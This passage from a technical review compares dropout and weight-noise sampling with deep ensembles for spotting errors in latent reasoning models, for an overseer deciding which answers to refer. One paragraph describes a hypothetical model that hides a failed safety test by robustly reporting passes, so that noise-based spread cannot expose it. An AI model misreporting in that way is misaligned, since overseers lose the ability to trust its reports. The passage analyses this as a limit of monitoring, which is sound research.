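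### Making the chain vary

You et al. applied dropout after the feed-forward layer in every block of the network. Wang et al. turned it on only while COCONUT was producing its hidden vectors and turned it off for the answer. If the model also picks the most likely token at each step of the answer, any disagreement between final answers must come from the hidden vectors. This isolates variation in the reasoning better than most tests on written solutions, where token sampling adds variation too.

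This method adds weight noise only during the latent chain, so it may not reveal a wrong answer that the network had already reached while reading the question. An ordinary model has no separate latent phase, so an operator who wants to test its hidden reasoning must also add noise during the forward passes that read the question.

You and colleagues recommend very different amounts of noise for different networks. Models built on GPT-2 work well with dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 to 0.7. For models built on a Llama network with about a billion weights, they recommend 0.01 to 0.03 for both. This fits the damage that Liu and colleagues saw when they applied 1% dropout to a larger Llama. But the right amount of noise doesn't depend only on the base network, since Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, got steady gains from a dropout rate of 0.1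 with a version of CODI built on the same small Llama.

The two kinds of noise also move the chain differently. You et al. measured diversity as the average difference in direction between the hidden vectors of different runs. Diversity stayed about level over the six steps with dropout but rose and fell with Gaussian noise, because the same amount of noise changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. In two-dimensional plots, dropout pushed the chains along particular directions, whereas Gaussian noise scattered them evenly around the undisturbed chain. Dropout was therefore better at reaching right answers to hard questions, which tended to lie further from that chain, and Gaussian noise was less likely to disrupt right answers to easy questions.

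You et al. take the steady diversity under dropout as a sign that the noise tracks the model's own uncertainty. It could just as well mean that the noise from dropout scales with the size of the vectors it disturbs. To support their interpretation, they would have to show that diversity is higher on questions the model gets wrong.

### More attempts and more right answers

You et al. judged the noise by pass@N, the share of problems that at least one of $N$ runs solves. Besides the small COCONUT and CODI models, they tested Latent-SFT, which has about a billion weights, and Render-of-Thought, which has 2 or 4 billion. MultiArith is a set of easy arithmetic problems.

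| Model and test | One run, no noise | Pass@8 with dropout | Pass@16 with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-SFT, GSM8K | 0.445 | 0.585 | 0.649 |
| Latent-SFT, MultiArith | 0.934 | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Render-of-Thought 4B, GSM8K | 0.375 | 0.394 | 0.397 |
| Render-of-Thought 4B, MATH500 | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.220 |
| Render-of-Thought 2B, GSM8K | 0.233 | 0.257 | 0.257 |

On GSM8K, Latent-SFT's pass@16 is about 20 percentage points higher than the share of problems the ordinary run solves. For Render-of-Thought, the gain is only about 2 points.

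Neither result shows whether disagreement predicts error. The larger Render-of-Thought model had a Pass@16 of 0.397 on GSM8K, meaning it failed on about 60% of the problems in all 16 runs. The spread of answers would be an excellent warning if those runs gave 16 different wrong answers, but no warning if they all gave the same one. Pass@16 can't distinguish these cases because it only measures whether at least one run was correct.

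### Search and uncertainty are different aims

In *GTS*, Wang and colleagues measured whether noise made a model more likely to reach the right answer. They ran COCONUT with noise 32 times on each GSM8K question, took the run with the highest odds for the first token of the correct answer, and compared those odds with the odds in a run without noise. With a dropout rate of 0.1, the log-odds rose by 1.09 on average, which roughly triples the odds. With a rate of 0.5, they fell by 0.87, so even the best of 32 noisy runs was worse on average than a run without noise.

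Even so, the stronger dropout changed the model's predictions much more. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the run without noise, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A large spread can therefore come from damage to the reasoning, as it can in models that write out their steps.

The proposed remedy is the Gaussian Thought Sampler, a small network attached to a latent reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. At each step it reads the current hidden vector and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the noise to add. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for noise that leads to right answers. It beat dropout and plain Gaussian noise on pass@N when N was moderate or large, even though plain noise often produced a larger number of different answers.

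The sampler isn't designed to approximate a posterior. According to an appendix, this is because running a latent model many times in the hope of getting one right answer is a search, and an accurate posterior isn't necessarily the best guide for it. Gal and Ghahramani, by contrast, use dropout passes to estimate uncertainty about the weights.

Noise settings tuned for pass@N, including the ranges that You and colleagues recommend, may be poor settings for detecting errors. Suppose one kind of noise makes exactly one run in 16 right on every question and scatters the other answers. Pass@16 would be perfect, but every question would have the same spread, so the overseer could not use the spread to decide which ordinary answers to refer. Now suppose another kind of noise never changes a right answer and turns each wrong one into a variety of other wrong ones. Pass@16 would be no higher than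 the accuracy of a single run, yet the spread would separate wrong answers from right ones perfectly.

### Votes among latent runs

A majority vote is closer to what the overseer needs, because it improves on a single run only if common answers are right more often than rare ones. Wang and colleagues ran the GPT-2 version of COCONUT, with dropout on, up to 32 times on each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. At least one run was right on 44.4% of the problems. The majority vote was right on 32.2%, barely more than the 31.1% for a single run.

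You et al. found a larger benefit in one of their comparisons. Voting solved 33.6% of GSM8K problems, while picking answers with an untrained scoring network, which should be close to random, solved 28.9%. On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the figures were 6.1% and 5.8%. So agreement between latent runs gives some information about which answer is right, but not much on hard problems.

This may be because wrong runs in the COCONUT study often gave the same answer. On an average problem, 9.8 of the 32 runs were right and 22.2 were wrong, and 15.9 of the wrong runs (about 72%) gave the same wrong answer. The runs produced an average of only 3.2 distinct answers per problem.

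These averages mix easy problems with hard ones, so they don't show how often the model was right when its runs agreed. Wang and colleagues also tried picking the run whose answer had the highest probability. This solved only 30.7% of the problems, and they concluded that COCONUT is poorly calibrated. The test doesn't establish that, because a model can be well calibrated across questions even if picking its most confident run on each question doesn't help. For example, it could correctly give a probability of 0.9 to every run on an easy question and 0.3 to every run on a hard one.

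No published study appears to test whether weight noise can tell a trained latent reasoning model when to abstain. Anyone who has already run these models for pass@N could do the experiment with little extra work. They would sort the questions by how much the runs agreed, then report the accuracy of the ordinary answer at each level of agreement.

### NoisyCoconut

*NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) sorts answers by agreement and lets the model abstain. But it uses ordinary language models that were not trained for latent reasoning, and it adds noise to the hidden vectors, not the weights.

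Jerge and Evans's program feeds a model's hidden vector back as its next input for up to eight steps, then lets the model write an answer. In the main experiments, they add noise once, to the first hidden vector after the question, and the noise is a fifth as long as that vector. They chose this strength by raising the noise until accuracy collapsed, then picking a level at which accuracy was still within 2 to 5% of normal. The system runs the model five times with different noise, accepts the most common answer if enough runs agree, and otherwise abstains.

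They tested five open models, which they list as having roughly 7 to 20 billion weights, on three benchmarks: GSM8K; GSM-Symbolic, which varies the same kind of problem; and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions at that level of agreement, followed by the error rate on those questions.

| Model | All 5 agree | 4 agree | 3 agree | Fewer |
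|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57%, 9% wrong | 17%, 22% wrong | 14%, 38% wrong | 12%, 65% wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39%, 6% wrong | 25%, 21% wrong | 20%, 31% wrong | 17%, 69% wrong |
| Mixtral | 52%, 7% wrong | 19%, 19% wrong | 15%, 33% wrong | 13%, 64% wrong |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59%, 5% wrong | 18%, 16% wrong | 12%, 28% wrong | 11%, 59% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39%, 5% wrong | 14%, 16% wrong | 16%, 31% wrong | 31%, 76% wrong |
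| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51%, 13% wrong | 23%, 36% wrong | 20%, 48% wrong | 7%, 80% wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27%, 14% wrong | 25%, 24% wrong | 32%, 51% wrong | 16%, 69% wrong |
| Mixtral | 26%, 23% wrong | 27%, 41% wrong | 32%, 56% wrong | 15%, 70% wrong |
| gpt-oss-20B | 48%, 61% wrong | 24%, 63% wrong | 20%, 64% wrong | 8%, 64% wrong |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36%, 17% wrong | 25%, 43% wrong | 27%, 60% wrong | 12%, 60% wrong |

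Jerge and Evans drew 1,000 questions for each test, but the counts behind these rows add up to only 800 or 900. The shares here use those smaller totals as denominators. Jerge and Evans divide by 1,000 instead, which puts coverage under unanimity on GSM8K between 31% and 53%.

The signal is good on GSM8K. An overseer who accepted only Qwen's unanimous answers would cover 57% of the questions, and 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Accepting answers with at least four votes would raise coverage to 75% and the error rate to 12%, and accepting those with at least three would raise them to 88% and 16%. The counts imply an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the model. On GSM-Symbolic, unanimous answers were wrong 3 to 8% of the time.

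The MMLU results are harder to reconcile with the paper's claims. According to the abstract, unanimity cuts errors from 40–70% to below 15%. The 40–70% range is the error rate on questions where few runs agreed, whereas the models' overall error rate on GSM8K was 27–38%. On MMLU, three of the five models had error rates above 15% even when all five runs agreed. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 for four of the models and 0.52 for gpt-oss-20B, whose unanimous answers were hardly more accurate than its most divided ones.

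Jerge and Evans had to alter the method for gpt-oss-20B. The model produced degenerate text when they fed back its last layer's vector, even without noise, so they used the first layer's vector instead. This change can't fully explain the MMLU result, because the altered method did well on GSM8K. The model also answered only 37% of MMLU questions correctly in ordinary use, possibly because of a fault in the prompt or in how the program read the answers. Whatever the cause, five runs through the same faulty system agreed with each other about as often as Qwen's runs did.

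The main gap is that Jerge and Evans never compare abstention with and without noise, so temperature sampling alone might give nearly the same error rates at each level of agreement. Liu and colleagues did run that control for their own activation noise and found a modest benefit. Jerge and Evans do compare the accuracy of votes with and without noise, using equal compute. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose from 71.0% for a single ordinary run to 76.4% for a vote among five runs without noise, and to 78.2% with noise. The runs without noise must have differed through token sampling, since identical runs couldn't have improved the vote so much. Most of the gain therefore needed no noise, and the remaining 1.8 points could be chance.

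This also does not test reasoning that leaves no text. In an example from the appendix, two runs on a problem about popcorn both write out their steps. One works in English, halves the wrong number and gets 247, while the other switches to Chinese and gets the correct 285. The noise disturbs the start of the reasoning, but an overseer could still read the rest.

### Answers given without written steps

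When an ordinary model answers immediately, the probability it gives to its answer may already be a useful signal. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.044 for Llama-3.1-8B answering without reasoning. The error rose to 0.104 with a little written reasoning and fell to 0.015 with a lot. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion weights, had an error of 0.035 without reasoning. Despite this good average calibration, a separate measure in the same study found overconfidence in both models.

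*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared this kind of probability with agreement between sampled answers, in models that take images as well as text. When the models answered without written reasoning, the probability was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, but agreement was best in 13 of 16 when they wrote out their reasoning. One likely reason is that written steps can vary between samples and lead to different answers, whereas samples of an immediate answer are repeated draws from one set of probabilities.

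These studies used no weight noise, and calibration isn't the same as ranking. But they do identify the single-pass signal that weight noise would have to outperform on immediate answers. Weight-noise sampling has one advantage here, because each noisy pass gives a complete probability distribution for a one-token answer, so the entropy formula applies directly without counting votes.

### Agreement that has nothing to do with being right

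A latent model's runs may agree because its training made the chain resistant to noise. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that CODI's hidden vectors behave like a stable attractor, settling towards the same region as the steps go on. If so, an early disturbance would tend to fade before the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

The measurements in *GTS* are consistent with this. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 moved CODI's predictions by 0.01 on the Jensen–Shannon scale, compared with 0.05 for COCONUT. But the CODI model tested was built on a larger network and solved more problems, so its smaller spread may partly reflect better knowledge. Either way, an overseer who applied COCONUT's cut-off to CODI would refer far too few answers.

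Runs may also agree because the model barely uses its chain. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion weights to reason as COCONUT does, then swapped the hidden vectors between unrelated MMLU questions. Only 8 to 23% of the answers changed, and accuracy stayed about the same. Swapping written steps changed 53 to 75% of the answers and cut accuracy sharply. They conclude that the hidden vectors are little more than placeholders and that the network computes its answer elsewhere. If dropout were applied only to such a chain, runs would agree on almost any question.

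This can't be true of every latent model. Dropout on COCONUT's chain raised the share of GSM8K problems with at least one right answer from 31% to 44%, so those vectors do affect the answers. Multi-step arithmetic probably needs the chain more than multiple-choice questions do, and Zhang and colleagues trained their models on logic puzzles, not on MMLU. An evaluator can repeat the swap on the model and questions at hand. If swapping entire chains hardly changes the answers, a small spread in answers when noise is added to the chain is no reason to trust those answers.

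Confidence within the chain can be misleading too. *ThinkRouter* (2026) examined latent reasoning in which every step still has token probabilities. In most cases, chains that led to wrong answers had fewer low-confidence steps than chains that led to right ones. It proposes that noise builds up over the steps until the model drifts into a line of reasoning that its evidence doesn't support, and grows more confident as it goes.

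### Training on the noise

Developers have begun to use dropout to train latent models, which may change what the spread means. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) applies a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question many times and learns from how each run's reward compares with the group's average. If 8 of 32 runs are right and earn a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right runs more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of –0.25. Without noise, COCONUT gives 32 identical runs, so every run's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

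Jung draws one dropout pattern for each run and keeps it through all six hidden steps, so each run uses a single altered network. The method raised the GSM8K score of a COCONUT model with 1.5 billion weights from 27.3% to 29.0%. The same network had scored 62.5% before its latent training.

Following Gal and Ghahramani, Jung describes each pattern as a sample from a posterior. But training for reward doesn't push the runs towards the disagreement expected of posterior samples. Suppose three answers to a question have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being right. The expected reward is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.34, if the runs split in those proportions, but 0.40 if every run gives the first answer. Training therefore favours unanimity, even when the unanimous answer has a 60% chance of being wrong. Jung also drops questions that fewer than 20% or more than 95% of the runs get right. This concentrates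 the training on questions with mixed results, where disagreement would have been a useful warning.

SLPO, a method from You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, trains the spread itself. At each hidden step the program makes $K = 4$ dropout passes, giving vectors $z_t^{(1)}, \dots, z_t^{(K)}$ of length $d$, and summarises them as a Gaussian distribution:

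$$\mu_t = \frac1K \sum_k z_t^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_k \bigl\lVert z_t^{(k)} - \mu_t \bigr\rVert^2 + \epsilon$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the variance above zero. Training then changes both $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ to make the hidden vectors from successful runs more probable under this distribution. It widens the spread if a successful run's hidden vector is further from the mean than $\sigma_t$ per coordinate, and narrows it if the vector is closer.

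This could make the spread a better warning, because the spread would grow on questions where the model's usual reasoning fails but a different line of reasoning succeeds. But when every run on a question fails, no run is better than the others, so the question provides no signal for changing the spread. Overseers most need help with these questions, because none of the model's answers are right.

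SLPO raised pass@8 and pass@16 in all 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was for a Llama version of COCONUT on MultiArith, where pass@8 rose from 45% to 57%. Training also reshaped the hidden trajectories. Consecutive vectors in a chain differed more from each other, but the chain as a whole covered fewer independent directions. These results don't show whether the spread became a better or worse indicator of errors, and neither do Jung's accuracies, which come from runs with dropout off. An evaluator has to measure that again after any such training.

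SLPO also lets the model decide when to stop reasoning, up to a limit of 12 hidden steps. The model used longer chains on questions it failed more often, with a correlation of 0.26 on the test set. So chain length, which weakened the case for TokUR on written solutions, can also be an alternative to weight-noise sampling for hidden reasoning, and measuring it takes only one run.

### Stable mistakes and misreporting

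Disagreement can't expose an error that all the runs share. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about sampled solutions in general, which may all rest on the same misconception. In the NoisyCoconut results for GSM8K, between 6% and 23% of each model's wrong answers were unanimous. More runs would measure the agreement more precisely but wouldn't correct those answers. Stronger noise would make the runs disagree on some of them, but it would also cause disagreement on right answers.

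Shortcuts are a likely source of such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their COCONUT models learned superficial patterns, for instance by making some options correct more often than others, and found that the models consistently relied on such patterns. A model that has learned to favour option C doesn't need a delicate chain of reasoning to choose it, so the choice can survive a lot of weight noise.

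An answer can also be stable because the model has reason to misreport. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies how to detect misaligned reasoning in models that think in hidden vectors, where overseers have no text to inspect. Suppose a model works out that a component will fail a safety test, but it was rewarded in training for reporting passes. If its tendency to report passes is robust to the noise, every disturbed version of the network will report a pass, and the spread will be as small as for an honest answer. If the noise disrupts the tendency in some runs, the spread will grow and the overseer will refer the case to an expert. But the score would look the same as one produced by ordinary doubt about a hard question, so the expert would have no reason to suspect concealment.

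## How it compares with ensembles on calibration and error detection

Every noisy run starts from the same trained weights, so the runs share whatever mistakes that training produced. A deep ensemble avoids some of these shared mistakes because the engineer trains several networks separately from different random starts. The engineer then averages their predictions and measures their disagreement with the same entropy formula. Few people can afford to train a large language model several times, but ensembles of smaller networks show what weight-noise sampling misses.

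### Why separate training runs can disagree

A large network can fit its training data in many ways. Suppose the right option in a set of multiple-choice questions is usually both the most relevant and the longest. One network may learn to pick the most relevant option, while another learns to pick the longest. Both do well in training, but they disagree about a new question whose longest option is irrelevant. Dropout removes some parts of the second network, which usually makes it slightly worse at picking the longest option but is very unlikely to make it pick by relevance instead.

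Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, write an ensemble of $S$ networks with weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_S$ as a distribution made of spikes:

$$q(\omega) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\delta(\omega - \omega_s)$$

Here $\delta$ puts all its probability on one point. An ensemble's spikes can lie in different modes, which are separate regions of weight space where the network fits the data well, whereas dropout stays around a single mode. But ensembles give no estimate of the uncertainty around each mode, as the tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

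Separate training also does not remove mistakes that come from the data. If most of the documents in a training set repeat the same false date, every network in the ensemble will probably learn it, and their agreement will be as misleading as agreement between noisy passes.

### Dropout against ensembles on photographs

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. In one test, which resembles the overseer's decision, they keep only the predictions above a confidence threshold and measure their accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues object that some methods are generally more confident than others, so the same threshold keeps a different number of predictions for each. They recommend comparing accuracy after rejecting the same number of predictions from each method.

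Their own study asks how large an ensemble would have to be to match another method. They trained 128 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 50 networks on the larger ImageNet collection. For a method $m$ that uses $k$ passes, the deep ensemble equivalent is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\bigl\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{ens}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k) \,\bigr\}$$

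The calibrated log-likelihood (CLL) is the average logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by one number before turning them into probabilities, and evaluators choose the number that works best on held-out data. If 50 dropout passes match the CLL of an ensemble of two networks, their deep ensemble equivalent is 2.

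Dropout and other methods that add noise around a single trained network were in the weakest of three groups. Many methods needed dozens of passes to match an ensemble of a few separately trained networks. The best alternatives to ensembles saved the weights at several points in a training run that moved between modes. On the CIFAR sets, these methods typically needed a fifth to a half as much training as an ensemble of equal quality, but some needed up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction.

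Temperature scaling also weakened the case for using dropout instead of an ordinary network. When Ashukha and colleagues scaled both on CIFAR-10, a single WideResNet came close to one with dropout, though a gap remained for the older VGG design. So on WideResNet, fitting a temperature and running the network once gave most of the benefit that dropout had seemed to add.

Test-time augmentation, which gives each pass a differently cropped or flipped copy of the image, was another low-compute alternative. A network with both dropout and augmentation did about as well as an ordinary network with augmentation alone. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that, in language models, adding noise to the embeddings located wrong steps better than TokUR, which adds noise to the weights.

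The deep ensemble equivalent partly measures accuracy, since the correlation between calibrated log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.95. An ensemble can therefore score well by making fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at detecting them.

### Why AUROCs from different models mislead

Using AUROC instead doesn't solve this problem. Each model makes different errors, so each model's AUROC for detecting its own errors measures performance on a different task. Ashukha and colleagues warn against comparing these AUROCs directly.

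Suppose a single network answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. It gives five of the wrong answers more uncertainty than any right answer, but its scores for the other five are no better than random, so its AUROC is 0.75. An ensemble gets the first five right but still misses the other five, again with random scores, so its AUROC is only 0.5. If the overseer refers the five most uncertain answers from each system, the single network leaves 5 errors among the 95 accepted answers (5.3%), and the ensemble leaves 4.75 on average (5.0%). The ensemble is slightly safer despite its much worse AUROC, and it made half as many mistakes before any referrals.

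The warning also applies to comparisons between noisy and ordinary runs when each is graded on its own answers, as in the test by Liu and colleagues. An evaluator can avoid the problem by having every method score the same fixed set of answers. If a method also changes the answers, the evaluator should compare error rates at equal coverage.

### How close an ensemble comes to the posterior

Ensembles were long regarded as a practical alternative to Bayesian methods, not as a way to approximate the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested this view with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produces correct samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough. They ran it on 512 specialised chips. For CIFAR-10, this took the equivalent of more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data and produced 720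 sampled networks from three independent chains.

They then used two measures to compare these samples with methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of test images on which the method and the samples choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, and a lower value means a closer match.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
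|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Variational inference with independent Gaussian weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Simple cheap sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Best cheap sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One long chain, compared with the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |

The ensemble came much closer to the posterior than variational inference did. Variational inference is the method in the table most like weight-noise sampling, because it puts Gaussian noise around one trained network. Dropout was not in the comparison, so the result is evidence against it only by analogy. The paper's discussion ranks the ensemble ahead of two low-compute samplers on total variation, but its figures put the ensemble slightly behind them.

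The ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, although only the single network was further from the posterior than variational inference. Good calibration on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a method's spread resembles a Bayesian posterior.

The explanation based on modes is complicated by a single long chain that produced nearly as much variety in its predictions as several chains did, even though it almost certainly never jumped between isolated modes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that one connected region of good weights can contain networks that behave very differently. The chain reached these networks through tens of thousands of small steps guided by the training loss, whereas dropout makes one unguided random change. So dropout may be limited both because it can't leave the region around the trained weights and because it explores that region badly.

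### Combining the two methods

An engineer could also add noise to each member of an ensemble. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) did this with dropout and similar methods, and compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial data and CIFAR images. In some settings, the noisy ensembles came closer to the posterior than a plain ensemble.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of Bayesian ones. On familiar data, the ordinary ensembles generally did as well or better once they had enough members. This is compatible with the earlier finding about closeness to the posterior, because it concerns performance on test data. The added noise may help an engineer limited to a few networks, although Djupskås and colleagues found that dropout made their small ensembles slightly worse.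 With many networks, the gain seems to disappear.

More careful sampling around each network may do better. In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that recent samplers take about as long to run as ordinary training if they start from a trained network. In their example, networks with three hidden layers of 16 units predict the noise made by aircraft wing sections. One chain with 1,000 samples gave better predictions than an ensemble of 10 networks. An ensemble needed 35 networks to match the chain, and training them took longer.

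They also collect results from larger networks. On CIFAR-10, with an 11-million-weight network, sampling had an average log-likelihood of –0.26, compared with –0.30 for an ensemble. This corresponds to a typical probability for the right class of 0.77 instead of 0.74. With a 22-million-weight network on another set of photographs, the typical probability rose from 0.37 to 0.46 while accuracy stayed at 77%, so the gain came entirely from better probabilities.

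A paper that argues for sampling uses these examples as support, so an independent comparison might be less favourable. The extra computation has also moved from training to use. Every saved sample requires its own pass, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one from an ordinary network. They want researchers to find ways to compress the samples into a smaller set.

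### One larger network, and the disagreement it may hide

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single larger network can match much of an ensemble's benefit. If so, an ensemble of five should be compared with one network that uses about as much compute as all five together. But a single network has no members to compare, so the overseer would get better probabilities but no disagreement score.

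Kirsch argues that the disagreement may shrink even if someone trains several of these larger networks. His argument starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Let $\mathcal{E}$ stand for the choice of sub-ensemble and $\theta$ for the choice of a single network. Mutual information then splits into two parts:

$$I[Y;\theta] \;=\; \underbrace{I[Y;\mathcal{E}]}_{\text{between sub-ensembles}} \;+\; \underbrace{I[Y;\theta \mid \mathcal{E}]}_{\text{within them}}$$

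Suppose each network gives answer A a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. The networks disagree strongly, with a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If we average them in many equal groups and treat each group as one model, the disagreement between groups is 0.184 nats for groups of two, 0.087 for groups of four and 0.027 for groups of twelve. The networks haven't changed and the total is still 0.368, but with groups of twelve nearly all the disagreement is inside the groups, so someone who sees only the group averages can't detect it.

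Kirsch tested this with 24 separately trained image classifiers. They are described as Wide-ResNet-28-1, a small design, in the text and appendix, though one caption has ResNet-50. He divided them into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the measured disagreement between them shrank towards zero on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images like the training data also fell. The drop was modest, but Kirsch considers it enough to erase the advantage of the best methods over simple ones.

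He then conjectures that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. If so, several wide networks would agree for the same reason the groups of twelve do.

Kirsch looked for the hidden disagreement by training ten sets of masks on one wide digit classifier. Each set switches off some rows and columns of the weight matrices, leaving a smaller network. Training rewarded masks that differed from one another but still let each small network classify the digits. The ten networks recovered most of the mutual information found in a real ensemble of ten wide networks. The method is close to MC dropout, except that MC dropout picks its masks at random.

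The recovery is weaker evidence than it first appears. Kirsch's training method searched for masks that differed, so the search itself may have produced some of the disagreement. The recovered ensemble was also worse at spotting unfamiliar images than the ordinary output of the wide network it came from.

A second method gets differing predictions without training for them. Many image classifiers average their scores over all parts of the image as a last step. Kirsch removed that step from four large pretrained models and treated each part's scores as a separate prediction. For the ResNet-family models, rejecting images based on disagreement between these predictions gave higher accuracy on the remaining images than rejecting them based on the original model's entropy, but calibration got worse. Applying temperature scaling to the original model closed much of the accuracy gap. Kirsch calls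 the results mixed but promising.

The shrinking disagreement is a mathematical result for explicit ensembles of ensembles, and experiments show a similar decline as small digit classifiers get wider. Kirsch acknowledges that it is a conjecture that implicit averaging causes the decline in single networks. He tested no language models, so applying the conjecture to them is a further step. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) cites his work as an argument that distributions over weights may represent uncertainty poorly in very large models, but the citation adds no evidence about those models.

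Osband's one-layer network shows the same kind of averaging under dropout, since its relative spread shrinks as units are added. But even light dropout lowered Llama's accuracy, so noise can still affect a large language model. An evaluator could settle the question for a given family of models by applying the same relative amount of noise to several sizes and comparing how large the spread is and how well it ranks errors.

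### Whether the two uncertainty scores separate

If the epistemic score measures missing knowledge, it should fall as the training data grow, and it should carry information that the average prediction doesn't. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes, 2025) tested both predictions on artificial data with known true probabilities. Each data point lay on a plane and belonged to one of two classes, with probabilities that depended only on its distance from the centre. Six methods, including MC dropout and an ensemble, were trained on 250 to 10,000 points.

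On familiar points, all six methods gave reasonably calibrated probabilities, which improved with more data. As data increased, the average spread fell or stayed level for five of them, including dropout and the ensemble, but rose for evidential deep learning, in which a single network learns to predict its own uncertainty.

The second check went less well. For every method, the spread roughly followed

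$$\sigma \propto \sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability. If the constant is 0.2, an average of 0.5 gets a spread of 0.1 and an average of 0.9 gets 0.06, whether the doubt comes from overlapping classes or from too little data. To the extent that the relation holds, ranking answers by spread gives the same order as ranking them by how close the average is to an even split. The overseer would then learn nothing from the spread that the average had not already revealed. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their simple datasets.

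Kirsch's digit classifiers gave a similar result. Their mutual information distinguished digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.824 for the narrowest networks and 0.848 for the widest. Total entropy did slightly better, with 0.833 and 0.851. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested many estimators on the larger ImageNet dataset and found no pair that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

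Failure to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge matters most if the overseer wants to act on the cause of the uncertainty. A question with several possible readings should go back to the person who asked it, and a question beyond the model's knowledge should go to an expert. The scores may help the overseer decide which answers need attention, but they are a poor basis for deciding where to send the question.

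### Ensembles of language models

Because full retraining takes so much compute, most ensembles of language models share one frozen base and vary only small adapters. The members therefore share the base's factual errors, which limits how much they disagree. Adding noise only to the adapters has the same limitation.

Ensemble members can also become alike during training. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) trained five adapters together on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to search for better solutions to mathematical problems such as packing circles into a square. Every adapter learned from the same attempts and rewards. Within two to three epochs (rounds of training), the adapters were responding to almost the same directions in their input, and their mutual information had fallen nearly to zero. This drop did not reflect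 growing knowledge.

Riaz and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions. Mutual information was then 1,000 to 10,000 times higher, and the best solution improved on three of the four problems. The programme used disagreement to encourage exploration, and the penalty may help with that even if the disagreement it creates is unrelated to error, so these results don't show that the same score can find wrong answers.

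The method averages the mutual information over only the 7% of tokens where the adapters disagree most, which would be useful to overseers. Most tokens in a program are punctuation and standard phrases on which every adapter agrees, so averaging over all tokens would dilute the signal, while summing would give longer answers higher scores. The same rule could be tested with TokUR on mathematics solutions.

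In one language-model experiment that Sommer and Rügamer report, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 model. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.95, but the model became slightly worse at predicting English text. The baseline was a single model, not an ensemble, and the experiment tested detection of unfamiliar text, not errors. Sommer and Rügamer consider the benefits for open-ended writing still unclear and expect greater benefits where a language model chooses among fixed options, as in medical triage.

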